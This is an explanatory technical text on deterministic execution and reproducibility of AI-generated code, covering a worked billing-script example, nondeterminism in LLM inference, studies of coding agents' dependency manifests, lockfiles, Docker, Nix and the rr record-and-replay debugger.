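# Determinism and Reproducibility When Running AI-Generated Code

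## What makes a program run the same way twice

Deterministic execution means running a program so that its code, environment and declared inputs fully determine the result. Software engineers have long cared about this when debugging, building packages and keeping copies of a database in sync. It now also matters for coding agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, writing code or calling a tool and then using the result to continue. An agent's code may run before anyone has read it. Someone who later wants to know what happened has the code and the output of one run, and that output is weak evidence if the same code could give a different one next time.

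A program that runs the same way twice isn't necessarily correct. For example, a billing program with the wrong tax rate can print the same wrong bill every time it runs.

### A run and its four arguments

It helps to write a run as a function:

*y* = *f*(*c*, *e*, *x*, *s*)

Here *c* is the code. The environment, *e*, covers the operating system, the language interpreter, the installed packages, the settings and the processor. The input, *x*, is every value the program reads from outside while it runs, including files, the clock, random bytes and network replies. The schedule, *s*, is the order in which concurrent threads execute their steps. The result, *y*, is everything the run produces, including printed output, files and sent messages.

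Meta (2022), which describes Hermit, a tool that makes Linux programs repeatable, expresses much the same idea as a type signature. A test's true signature is closer to `Fn(Input, ThreadSchedule, RNG, NetworkResponses) -> Output` than to the `Fn(Input) -> Output` a programmer has in mind. RNG is the random number generator, and the programmer doesn't control most of these parameters. On this view, the function never changes, so when two runs differ, at least one argument differed, usually one that nobody had written down.

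Suppose someone asks an agent for a script that totals a firm's unpaid invoices in dollars, with a late fee on the overdue ones. The agent might return the script below and a helper, `amount_due`, that reads the amount from one invoice file and adds the fee if the due date has passed.

```python
import datetime, os, threading, uuid
import requests

today = datetime.date.today()
names = os.listdir("unpaid")
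rate = requests.get(RATE_SERVICE).json()["USD"]
bill_id = uuid.uuid4()
total = 0.0

def add(batch):
    global total
    for name in batch:
        total = total + amount_due(name, today) * rate

half = len(names) // 2
a = threading.Thread(target=add, args=(names[:half],))
b = threading.Thread(target=add, args=(names[half:],))
a.start(); b.start()
a.join(); b.join()
print(bill_id, today, total)
```

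Nobody passes this script an argument, and yet almost every line takes something in.

### Where the variation comes from

A program that calls `date.today()` can give different results on different days because the call reads the machine's clock. For example, a program that calculates late fees adds no fee to an invoice due on 31 March if it runs that day, but adds one if it runs the next day. The result also depends on the machine's time zone, so a laptop set to Tokyo time and a server set to UTC get different dates for nine hours a day.

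**Directory and iteration order.** `os.listdir` returns names in no guaranteed order, and the same files copied to another disk may be listed differently. In this script, the order determines which invoices go to which thread and the order in which the amounts are summed. The iteration order of a set of strings can also change between runs, because Python mixes a new random number into its hash function each time it starts. Sorting the names before use removes the problem and adds only one word to the code.

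**Randomness.** `uuid4()` creates a random identifier, so two otherwise equal bills never match byte for byte. If a payment service uses that identifier to detect duplicates, it will treat the bill from a second run as new. The usual remedy is a seed, a starting number that makes a pseudo-random generator produce the same sequence each time. However, putting `random.seed(42)` at the top of the file would not affect `uuid4()`, which takes its bytes from the operating system rather than from Python's seeded generator.

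**Network replies.** The exchange rate changes over time. The service may also time out, return an error page or rename the field `USD`, and then the script stops without producing a bill. Recording the reply solves this for one run, but no setting on the user's machine can make the service return the same reply tomorrow.

**Package versions.** `import requests` names a library and no version, so an installation next month may fetch a newer release that behaves differently.

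**Environment variables and the machine itself.** The `requests` library reads proxy settings from environment variables, so a setting on a company laptop can route the rate query differently. Navarro Leija (2020) wrote in the mailing-list thread *Research on Reproducible Builds* that the default variables may leak details of the host, but unsetting too many causes strange errors that are hard to trace. *Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues, 2020) lists the kernel version, the number of processor cores and the processor's internal design among the things a program can observe. It also cites processor instructions for converting floating-point numbers whose documentation warns of unpredictable behaviour across processor generations.

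**Floating-point order.** A computer stores the amounts with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of adding can change the total. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical essay from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders gave 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the true sum, zero. Rounding to whole cents would hide errors of that size in nearly any bill, but a byte-for-byte comparison of two unrounded totals would fail.

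**Thread timing.** This can do far more damage to the total than rounding can, and it takes some counting to see why.

### How many ways two threads can run

Python runs the line that updates `total` in several steps. It loads the old total, then opens the invoice file, multiplies, adds and stores the new total. While thread A waits for the disk, thread B may load the same old total.

Take one invoice per thread, 100 dollars for A and 50 for B, and reduce each thread to two steps, a load and a store. A string of letters can then stand for a schedule, a notation that Meta also uses. There are six:

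| Schedule | Printed total |
|---|---|
| AABB, BBAA | 150 |
| ABBA, BABA | 100 |
| ABAB, BAAB | 50 |

Only two of the six give the right bill. In the other four, whichever thread stores last wipes out the other's work.

The number of possible schedules grows quickly with the number of threads and steps. If threads A and B each have ten indivisible steps in a fixed order, a schedule is determined by which ten of the twenty positions belong to A, so there are C(20,10) = 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 schedules. A third thread of ten steps raises the count to about 5.55 trillion. The operating system does not choose among these schedules with equal probability. On a lightly loaded machine, a few may account for nearly every run, while a harmful one appears once in several months. This is one cause of flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others although the code has not changed.

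Forcing the threads into a fixed order selects one of the 184,756 interleavings. If it resembles AABB, the bill is right every time, and the bug stays hidden until someone runs the script under another scheduler. If it resembles ABAB, the bill is wrong every time, which is arguably better because the bug is easier to notice. To learn how the code behaves under other interleavings, developers have to run it under many schedules on purpose.

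Another option is to make the schedule irrelevant. A lock around the update prevents a thread from loading the total while another is between its load and its store. If each invoice is also converted to whole cents before adding, every schedule yields the same total, because integer addition gives the same sum in any order. Where the code allows it, this seems to me better than fixing the schedule, because the total stays the same on a different machine.

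### Repeatable, reproducible, predictable, correct

With the script in view, the formula can separate several properties that people often run together.

Execution is *deterministic* if the same *c*, the same *e* and the same declared part of *x* give the same *y* on every run. Whether a program meets this definition therefore depends on which inputs it declares. As written, the script declares none. If it took the date as an argument, the date would become a declared input, and two runs for 31 March would have the same declared input.

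*Reproducibility* also requires that someone else, on another machine or at a later date, can obtain the same *y* from the same materials. Navarro Leija and colleagues make the same distinction. They define determinism as a guarantee of the same result on repeated runs on one machine, and reproducibility as determinism plus portability across machines. They make an exception for outside failures such as a full disk, so they promise only that two runs will agree or at least one will crash.

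*Replay* means running the code again while feeding it values recorded in an earlier run. A USENIX article (2017) on a system called Knockoff describes replay as starting from the same initial state, re-executing the computation, and supplying the logged value at each nondeterministic event. The log can be small, a few hundred bytes for a sample program whose execution produces megabytes of data. For the billing script, the log would hold the date, the list of names, the rate, the identifier, and the order of the thread steps. The invoice files would have to come from a preserved copy. A replay shows what the script did on that day with that rate, but not what it would do with a rate of zero.

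*Predictability* is how much a person or tool can tell about the output *y* before the run. A program that prints the millionth output of a seeded generator is repeatable, but nobody could predict the number by reading the code. Conversely, if a billing program uses a lock, whole cents, a date argument and a recorded rate, a reader could work out the bill in advance even though the identifier changes with each run.

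*Correctness* depends on whether *y* matches what somebody wanted, and the formula has no term for what somebody wanted. The firm's contract with its customers is neither code nor environment nor schedule, and at most a fragment of it appears in *x*. Holding all four arguments fixed therefore cannot show that the late fee is the agreed one.

### Variation in writing the code

So far *c* has been a given, but for agent-written code it is the output of an earlier process that also varies. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compares C++ code written by models and by people, notes that one prompt can yield structurally different programs on separate calls. It credits Ouyang and colleagues with the first systematic study of this effect, which they conducted on ChatGPT.

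A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word), and at zero the software always takes the highest-scoring candidate. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports the results of repeated runs at this setting. Mistral Medium produced 50 different outputs in 50 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced the same output every time. Claude Opus 4.6 produced between 6 and 11 versions per experiment, which differed in variable names, layout and comments but all passed every test.

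The differences can be more harmful. In the same study, Mistral Medium kept all 28 of the supplied tests in each of 50 runs, but none of 22 in a separate single-run comparison. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, found that repeatability varied 5.8-fold across nine models from seven providers, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature to zero, but three runs of the model in that study succeeded at nearly the same rate, close to 96%.

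*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) formally defines when two different programs can be treated as the same. A function π picks out the properties that later steps of the process depend on, such as tested behaviour, interfaces, new dependencies and security findings. Two results *y* and *y′* are equivalent when π(*y*) = π(*y′*). This definition fits the Opus case well, but someone has to choose π, and any property left out of it may differ from run to run without anybody noticing.

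### Why a model varies at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got identical bits each time. Differences between runs are often attributed to the GPU doing many additions at once, which finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this is mostly not the cause.

The trouble starts with batching, in which a server processes requests from several users together to use the hardware well. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Usually the change has no visible effect, but occasionally two candidate tokens have almost equal scores and the rounding reverses their ranking. The rest of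 the output then builds on a different word.

The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B for 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued by saying Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City". Setting a seed does not prevent this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draws in sampling, not the arithmetic. The effect can also change the function calls an agent makes, not just its wording. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran 188 function-calling queries and found that changing only the shape of the batch changed the generated call in two of them.

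Thinking Machines Lab's cure was to write batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 completions came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some tuning. The serving systems vLLM and SGLang soon adopted the approach, and later work has mostly tried to make it cheaper:

- Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a drop from 931 to 415 tokens per second when a single request out of eleven needed deterministic output. Their alternative generates tokens by the fast route, recomputes them in blocks of fixed shape, and rolls back where the two disagree. More than half of the requests needed no rollback.
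- *CoRun* (2026) pads the work so that the kernels see controlled shapes, and reports 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.
- Qi and colleagues fix the shape that a protected request sees while its companions change, and run at a little over twice the speed of vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

It is less clear whether the production modes are as deterministic as their names suggest. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the server splits a long prompt, and its reuse of earlier computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched throughout. On Gemma3-4B, all four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang showed mismatches in every category. The paper's own engine, also called Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof and passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The paper notes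 that its definition of determinism does not cover correctness, so an engine could satisfy it and still compute the wrong scores.

These guarantees hold for a fixed deployment. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that the number and type of GPUs can also change the output at temperature zero, so most of this work has achieved determinism but not reproducibility, as defined above. The methods are also part of the serving software, so customers of a hosted model cannot install them.

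### What a saved file makes possible

Much of this matters less for running code, because *c* is constant once the agent's script exists as a text file. The model might write something else tomorrow, but that would not change what this file does. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes code that agents create from the model's internal reasoning, and stresses that people and programs can execute and inspect such code. Mandl and colleagues cite Compiled AI as the limiting case, in which the model does all its work beforehand and a validated program then runs without it. The separation no longer holds if the agent rewrites the script before each run, or if the script itself calls a model. In the second case, the model's answer is another network reply in *x*, which can be recorded or avoided.

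One benefit of holding *e*, *x* and *s* steady is that a reviewer can reproduce a failure on demand. If the billing script prints 50 instead of 150, the reviewer can rerun it under the same schedule and stop it between the load and the store to inspect it. Navarro Leija and colleagues note that bugs that are hard to reproduce are much harder to fix. An agent asked to repair such a bug also has no reliable way to tell whether its repair worked.

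Reproducibility also allows a fair comparison of two versions of a program. If *c* and *c′* run with everything else equal, any difference in the bill comes from the edit. Otherwise, a changed total might reflect the edit, a new exchange rate or the hour of the day. Keeping everything else equal is hard, because the old schedule may not fit the new version's steps, and one extra call to a seeded generator shifts every random number that follows.

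A colleague can also check the result instead of relying on the agent's report that "the total was 150". With the script, a pinned environment, the recorded inputs and a hash of the output (a short fingerprint of its exact bytes), they can rerun the work and compare hashes. A match would show that these materials produce this output, but not that the recorded exchange rate was genuine.

### Why a sandbox does not supply this

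Developers commonly run agent-written code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach and therefore the damage it can do. Determinism limits how a run's result can vary, and a system can have either isolation or determinism without the other.

Running the billing script in an ordinary container with network access removes none of the sources of variation described above. The date still advances, the identifier is still random, the rate still changes and the two threads still race. Cutting off the network removes one source of variation, but only because the script then fails at the third step. Navarro Leija and colleagues state that Docker, the best-known container software, is neither deterministic nor portable, because many details of the host system and its processor remain visible inside the container.

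A container image helps with *e* because it carries a particular set of packages from one machine to another. The Dockerfile, the recipe for building that image, helps much less. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) tested 2,000 GitHub repositories containing a Dockerfile and found that only 56% produced an image. Of those images, 2.7% were bitwise identical when rebuilt. Changes to the build configuration raised the share, but 78.7% of the buildable Dockerfiles still gave differing images, with leftover caches, logs and unpinned versions among the main causes. Bitwise identity is a strict standard, since a differing timestamp in a log would not change a program's results, though an unpinned version might. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026), which rebuilt 5,298 images from GitHub workflows and compared them with the originals, notes that the research literature still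 often cites Docker as a means to reproducibility.

Meta proposed that systems should one day offer repeatability as a separate guarantee, like memory isolation or type safety. Developers would still need the sandbox, because a deterministic script can be harmful, such as one that deletes the `unpaid` directory after totalling it.

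## Missing dependencies in AI-generated projects: two clean-environment studies

When an agent writes a project, it usually also writes a manifest, a file that lists the outside packages the project needs. This is commonly `requirements.txt` in Python, `package.json` in JavaScript and `pom.xml` in Java. The manifest is the agent's description of the part of the environment *e* that a package manager can install. If the agent leaves out a package, the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time on a developer's laptop, because the package may already be installed there from earlier work.

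In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked three coding agents for complete projects, then tried to run each one on a machine reset to the same nearly bare state.

### 300 projects on a bare machine

The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Codex 0.52.0 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the same 100 prompts (40 for Python, 35 for JavaScript and 25 for Java), for a total of 300 projects. The tasks included web scrapers, data analysis, machine-learning pipelines and servers. Every prompt included instructions to provide all dependencies with their versions and to make the project "100% reproducible" in a clean environment.

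The researchers used a cloud server running Ubuntu 22.04, which they describe as holding only operating-system packages. For each project they installed what the manifest listed and ran the code. They call their measure *executable reliability*, the share of an agent's projects that run on the clean machine with nothing beyond what the agent supplied:

*E* = (projects that run unaided) / (prompts given)

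A project counted as a failure if a person had to add a package or edit a line. By this measure, 205 of the 300 projects (68.3%) ran.

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32 of 40 | 21 of 35 | 20 of 25 | 73% |
| Gemini | 40 of 40 | 25 of 35 | 7 of 25 | 72% |
| Codex | 35 of 40 | 19 of 35 | 6 of 25 | 60% |
| All agents | 89.2% | 61.9% | 44.0% | 68.3% |

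Fourteen of the 95 projects counted as failures did run but needed a database or web service to be fully functional. Counting them as successes would raise the overall success rate to 73%. But the researchers had also installed 20 packages on the clean machine, including their tracing tool. A project that didn't list one of those would have run anyway, which would inflate the rate.

Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures, although the paper's subtitle refers to "dependency gaps". Bugs in the code caused 50. Agents used wrong file locations, used variables before setting them, combined several files into one in a way that broke imports, or wrote malformed Java build files. Another 16 projects were too malformed to attempt, 4 had conflicts with the system, and the remaining 15 had assorted problems, such as two packages requiring incompatible versions of another. The text gives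 the share of projects with incomplete manifests as 13%, but the table it draws on lists 13 projects, which is 4.3%.

Executable reliability therefore mostly measures whether the code works at all. A project whose manifest names packages without versions can still get a full score if the versions available that day happen to work. Judging the manifests themselves requires comparing them with what the program uses.

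### Three lists for one project

Vangala and Malik (2026) make that comparison with three lists in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, refining a scheme from the earlier study. For example, a short Python script that reads a file of invoices with the data library pandas and prints monthly totals might have a manifest with one line, `pandas`.

| List | How to obtain it | Packages for this script |
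|---|---|---|
| Declared | Read the agent's first manifest | pandas |
| Installed | Ask the package manager after installation | pandas, numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata, six |
| Traced | Record which package files the running program opens | pandas, numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, six |

The first two rows are the paper's example. The five extra packages in the second row are transitive dependencies, meaning packages that pandas needs. The third row is based on the assumption that this run never opens a file from tzdata.

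Vangala and Malik describe the traced list as necessary and sufficient for the observed run and measure the other lists against it. A *phantom* dependency is one that the agent declared but the program never loaded. A *hidden* dependency is one that the program loaded but the agent never declared. *Bloat* is any package that the package manager installed but the program never loaded. The invoice script has no phantom dependencies. Four of the five packages it loaded are hidden dependencies, and one of the six installed packages is bloat.

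The agent left out numpy, although the prompts in this study asked for both direct and transitive packages, pinned to exact versions. Developers routinely leave it out too, because the package manager fetches it anyway. But without a pinned version, the script gets whichever compatible version of numpy pip selects on the day of installation.

The traced list holds only for the run that produced it. If the script loaded a spreadsheet library only when a user asked for Excel output, a trace of an ordinary run would miss it. The problem is worse in C++, because the compiler copies many libraries into the program and leaves no separate file to open. This largely explains the study's very low accuracy scores for C++ manifests, so those scores are weak evidence about the agents.

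### What working code can hide

The follow-up used 50 tasks, such as encrypting a file or generating a QR code. Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist) attempted each task in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, for a total of 600 projects. Claude Code then repeated its 200 projects twice in new conversations, bringing the total to 1,000. Each project started in a new container with little more than the language's own tools. If a project failed, a researcher pasted the error message into the conversation, and the agent had up to ten attempts to fix it.

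The share of projects that ran at the first attempt varied widely. Claude Code's rate was 96% in JavaScript and 18% in Java, while Gemini's was 32% in Python. After repairs, Claude Code reached 100% in all four languages, and no agent was below 94% in any language.

These results are surprising given those from the year before, when Claude Code got 80% of its Java projects right unaided and Gemini got every Python project right. The tasks, the machines and probably the models had changed, so we can't conclude that either agent got worse. But the difference weakens the case for Vangala and colleagues' advice that organisations should choose an agent by programming language.

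A functional test would have missed most of what Vangala and Malik found in the manifests, because phantom packages don't change what a program does, and neither do hidden dependencies as long as something else installs them. In JavaScript, about 49% of declared packages were phantoms and about 62% of the packages in use were hidden. `yargs`, a package for reading command-line options, was a phantom 46 times. Claude Code declared at least one outside package in 91.8% of the tasks that needed none, averaged over the four languages. When a security team scans manifests for packages with known flaws, phantoms cause false alarms, and a scanner that reads only the manifest never checks the hidden packages.

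The JavaScript figures probably make the projects look worse than they are, because the researchers read only `package.json`, and JavaScript projects conventionally record transitive packages in a separate lockfile.

Testing on a machine that already has many libraries installed also hides a project's reliance on them. Claude Code's C++ projects failed at the first attempt 32 times, and 28 of those failures occurred because a system library that the agent had assumed was present, such as OpenSSL, was missing. The same projects might well have passed on a developer's computer.

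### How far the agents agree

To compare two manifests for the same task, Vangala and Malik divide the number of packages on both lists by the number on either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If one agent declares pandas and click and another declares pandas, rich and typer, they share one of four distinct packages, so *J* is 0.25. Codex and Gemini averaged 0.073 in JavaScript, the lowest of the twelve combinations of language and agent pair. The paper's abstract reports this figure as 7%. The agents agreed most in Python, but even there no pair reached 0.5.

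Two competent programmers would often choose different libraries too, so low agreement is not an error in itself. The formula also gives zero whenever one agent declares a package and the other declares none. In JavaScript, Codex kept to the standard library more often than the other agents, which may partly explain the 7% agreement.

The repeated runs of Claude Code seem more informative because they involve one agent and one prompt. The researchers could compare all three runs on 183 combinations of task and language, and Claude Code never produced the same list of packages all three times. On average, the three manifests together named between five and six packages, almost none of which appeared in all three. The comparison ignored version numbers, so the real differences were at least as large. Approving the packages in one generated project therefore covers very few of those in the next,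 even if the prompt is the same.

### The claim about newer models

The abstract of the follow-up states that newer agents show "no meaningful improvement" and suggests that neither scale nor recency resolves the problem. The experiment doesn't test these claims, because it includes only one configuration per company and so doesn't compare older models with newer ones or small models with large ones. The paper identifies the models as Claude Opus with extended thinking, the latest Codex model, and Gemini in its highest reasoning configuration, without version numbers.

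The 2025 study can't be the earlier data point in this comparison, for the same reasons that the Java and Python figures can't be compared. A proper test would give the same tasks and prompts to several generations of one company's models in the same container and compare the manifests. The follow-up shows that three strong agents still wrote inconsistent manifests at the time of the study, but it leaves open whether the next generation will. Vangala and Malik call their results a snapshot.

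### Why a Dockerfile drifts

Putting the project in a container is the obvious response, and an agent will readily write a Dockerfile. Solarin gives a typical one:

```
FROM python:3.11-slim
RUN pip install flask requests
COPY app.py /app/
```

Two builds of this unchanged file produced images with different hashes. The first line names a tag, a label that the image's publisher can move to a newer image at any time. The second installs whichever versions of flask, requests and their transitive dependencies pip selects at build time. Installation also creates compiled Python files, which contain timestamps.

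Solarin's corrected version produced identical images. It identifies the base image by a hash of its contents instead of a movable tag, passes a fixed date to the build tools, and installs only Flask 3.0.0.

This is an improvement, but the test was easy to pass because both builds ran on the same platform in one experiment. The file pins the version of flask but not the versions of its dependencies, so a build next year could install newer ones.

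*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* measures the effect of such a delay. All the builds it repeated had worked in 2023, but less than two years later only 72% still produced an image. The researchers could compare packages in 1,096 pairs of old and new images, and only 70 pairs had the same version of every package. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Some of those changes would have been harmless or even beneficial, but an agent's Dockerfile that installs the latest packages can produce a different environment each time someone builds it.

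### What each remedy fixes

The simplest remedy is a version pin, such as `pandas==2.2.3` in place of `pandas`. A pin fixes the version of only the named package, so pandas's own dependencies, the interpreter and the system libraries can still change. This may be why pins help less than expected. In the same Docker study, the usual rules for writing Dockerfiles, including pinning, explained only about 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact version.

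A lockfile extends the pin to the whole list. A tool works out every package that the project needs, including the transitive ones, and writes down the exact version of each with a hash of the file to download. Here is one entry in the form that pip accepts:

```
six==1.16.0 --hash=sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
```

When hash checking is on, pip stops if a downloaded file does not match its hash or if a needed package is missing from the list. This detects a replaced file even if its version number is still 1.16.0. For the invoice script, the lockfile would have six entries instead of one. Vangala and colleagues recommend that researchers publish lockfiles with any generated code they use. A Python lockfile does not cover software from outside Python, though. For example, the barcode library pyzbar needs a system library called libzbar0, which even a complete lockfile would omit.

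A container image can supply the system libraries. Its digest is a hash of its contents, so `python@sha256:...` always refers to the same image, whereas the tag `python:3.11` may later refer to a different one. If a Dockerfile names only its base image by digest, the later installation steps can still install different versions. Naming the finished image by digest fixes all the installed software, even if nobody could rebuild that image from its Dockerfile, but someone has to keep the image available. The Docker study traced 3,620 published images to where their owners had stored them, and 2,079 were no longer accessible. Images are also large binary objects that are hard to audit or modify.

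The package managers Nix and Guix are designed to address this problem. They treat a package as a pure function of its declared dependencies, as *Lila* (2026) explains, and identify each build recipe by a cryptographic hash. If a library changes, the hash of everything built on it normally changes too, so two people with the same hash have the same recipe, down to the compiler. An agent working in Nix has to declare OpenSSL before the build can use it, which would have exposed the C++ assumptions above immediately. But the same recipe does not always produce the same bytes. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports that more than 99% of packages in the Nix collection could be rebuilt, but about 9.4% were not bit-for-bit identical.

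Reproducible builds are a set of practices for ensuring that the same source always compiles to a bit-for-bit identical file. They let users check a program they did not compile. If several people independently build the program and get the published hash, an attacker could have inserted a back door during compilation only by infecting all of their machines. This protects only the step from source to program.

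### Removing the build time

The most common obstacle is the date. Suppose a developer packs the invoice program into a zip archive on Monday and again on Tuesday. The archive stores each file's modification time, and each build creates some of those files anew, so the two archives differ even though the program is the same.

Reproducible Builds (2015), a specification from the project of that name, solves this with an environment variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`. It holds a number of seconds since the start of 1970, and build tools that support it must write that time wherever they would otherwise write the current one. The value has to depend only on the source code. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* guide gives a command that takes it from the last commit in Git, the version-control system:

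```
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=$(git log -1 --pretty=%ct)
```

If that commit dates from noon UTC on 1 March 2026, the variable is 1772366400 on both Monday and Tuesday, and both archives record that time. A related rule, timestamp clamping, replaces only later timestamps with this value, so older files keep their real dates.

Setting the computer's clock back would not work as well because the clock keeps running, so a tool that writes the time at the end of a build would write a different time whenever the build took longer.

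In Docker, the variable by itself changes only the dates in an image's metadata. The developer also has to turn on `rewrite-timestamp=true` to change the dates of the files inside. With both in place, another 209 of Solarin's 1,123 buildable Dockerfiles gave identical images. The variable doesn't pin packages, so `apt-get`, the installer on Ubuntu and Debian, fetches current versions unless the developer points it at an archive of past ones.

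It also has no effect on an ordinary program that reads the clock at runtime, so a test that fails after a certain date will still fail. For build tools that ignore the variable, DetTrace, the system described in *Reproducible Containers*, can enforce determinism at a layer below the tools.

### "The agent can just install it"

A developer might reasonably find all this excessive, since a missing package stops the program with an error that usually names it, and an agent can install it in seconds. The evidence supports much of this view. In the follow-up study, most repairs took one to three rounds, and Claude Code recovered from all 28 of its missing system libraries. Missing packages were also a minor cause of failure in 2025.

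The difficulty with installing missing packages on a live server is reproducibility, not speed. Suppose a reviewer approves the invoice script and its lockfile, and a customer then sends an Excel file. The script stops because pandas needs another package, openpyxl, to read it. The agent runs `pip install openpyxl` on the server, and the script works. The code hasn't changed, but it now runs with a package the reviewer never saw, in whatever version pip chose at the time. If the agent makes the same repair on a second server a month later, that server may get a different version. If the two servers then produce different totals, no one could tell why from the project's files.

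The agent may also have to guess what to install, because the name in the error is not always the package name. Python's `cv2` module, for example, comes from the package `opencv-python`. Vangala and Malik mention earlier work in which models recommended packages that did not exist, which researchers have linked to supply-chain attacks. An attacker can publish a harmful package under the invented name, and an agent that guesses that name may install it without recording the installation.

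In the follow-up study, each repair round could revise the code as well as the manifest, so approval of the first version did not cover the version that finally ran.

Agents can still make repairs. The agent can add openpyxl to the lockfile instead of installing it on the server, rebuild a clean container from that file and run the tests there. This takes a little longer, but the reviewer can judge a change of a few lines much more easily than an altered machine.

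A pinned package keeps its security holes until somebody updates it, and *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* found that this is partly why published advice on pinning is contradictory. One compromise in that literature is to pin everything and have a tool regularly propose updates as file changes, which someone can review before the new versions run.

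## Determinism enforced beneath the program: rr, DetTrace and WebAssembly

A lockfile and an image digest fix which software is installed, but a program can still read a different time, draw different random bytes and run its threads in a different order on each run. Its author can remove these sources of variation one at a time, but the agent that wrote the billing script removed none of them, and many programmers wouldn't have either. Another approach, which doesn't depend on the author's care, is to control the program from the layer beneath it.

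A Linux program has only a few ways to get a value from outside its own memory. It usually makes a system call, asking the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file, send data or report the time. A few processor instructions also return values that differ between runs. A tool that controls the system calls and these instructions controls nearly all of *x*, and if it also decides when each thread runs, it controls *s*.

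rr records the values that one run receives and supplies them again later. DetTrace and Hermit substitute fixed values, so every new run receives the same ones. WebAssembly, an instruction format for a virtual processor, leaves out most routes to the outside, and the program that hosts the code decides which to add.

### How rr records a run

rr is a free Linux debugger that Mozilla started for work on Firefox. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, explain that it relies on processors being mostly deterministic. Given the same memory, registers (the processor's own small storage slots) and inputs, a processor computes the same results, so a recorder only has to log the exceptions.

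Most of the log is system-call results. rr records them using ptrace, a Linux facility that lets one process pause and inspect another. When the billing script reads an invoice, rr pauses the thread at the system call, lets the kernel perform the read, pauses the thread again and copies whatever the kernel changed in registers and memory. rr needs a description of the memory that each kind of call can change. Writing these descriptions takes a lot of work, especially for `ioctl`, a catch-all call whose meaning depends on the device.

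Threads on separate cores could also change the same memory in an order that no log of system calls would capture, so rr runs one thread at a time and records when it switches. The billing script can still lose an invoice if rr switches threads between the load and the store, and the recording will then contain that mistake.

Signals, which are notifications of events such as an expired timer, are harder to replay because they can interrupt a program at any instruction. rr itself uses them to force thread switches. On replay, each signal has to arrive at exactly the same point as in the recording. To identify that point, rr saves the contents of the registers and a count of completed conditional branches (the places where a program either jumps or carries on). O'Callahan and colleagues found this to be the only reliable counter on modern Intel processors. Instruction counts are unreliable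 because the processor counts some instructions twice, for example when one has to restart because its data was not yet in memory.

The last group is processor instructions whose results can vary between runs. RDTSC reads the time-stamp counter, a running count that programs use as a high-precision clock. Linux can transfer control to rr when a program executes this instruction, and rr logs the value. RDRAND produces random numbers, and the developers found it in only one library, which rr patches. Another instruction can reveal which core a thread is using, so rr keeps all threads on one core during both recording and replay.

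### What happens on replay

During replay, the program's own instructions run again, but the kernel repeats very little of its work. rr stops the program at each recorded system call, skips the call, and writes the saved results into registers and memory. It opens none of the program's files and delivers no real signals. To reproduce a signal, it lets the program run to the recorded point and writes the state the signal would have produced. The processor's branch counter often interrupts dozens of instructions late, so rr sets the interrupt early, places a breakpoint at the right instruction, and runs to it repeatedly until the branch count and registers match the recording.

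If someone recorded the billing script on 31 March, a replay in June would print the same identifier, date and total, even without a network connection. If the script had also sent a payment, the replay would not send it again, so replaying a recording is a fairly safe way to study what an agent's code did.

rr also lets a developer work backwards from a wrong result. It saves checkpoints during replay, typically in less than ten milliseconds each, and simulates a backward step by replaying forward from an earlier checkpoint. This is less convenient for a Python script, because rr works on the machine instructions of the Python interpreter rather than on lines of Python.

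A recording repeats one past run but does not make the next one deterministic. If the developer starts the script again under rr, it fetches a new exchange rate, draws a new identifier and may switch threads at different points. The old recording also can't be used to test a repair, because the edited script may make different system calls that no longer match the log. O'Callahan and colleagues even added a "chaos mode" that makes thread scheduling more random during recording, because running everything on one core had hidden some bugs.

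The slowdown depends heavily on the program:

| Workload | Recording time | Replay time |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a source tree | 1.49× | 0.72× |
| Firefox form tests | 1.49× | 1.01× |
| Samba network test | 1.57× | 1.23× |
| JavaScript benchmark | 1.79× | 1.56× |
| Parallel software build | 7.85× | 11.93× |

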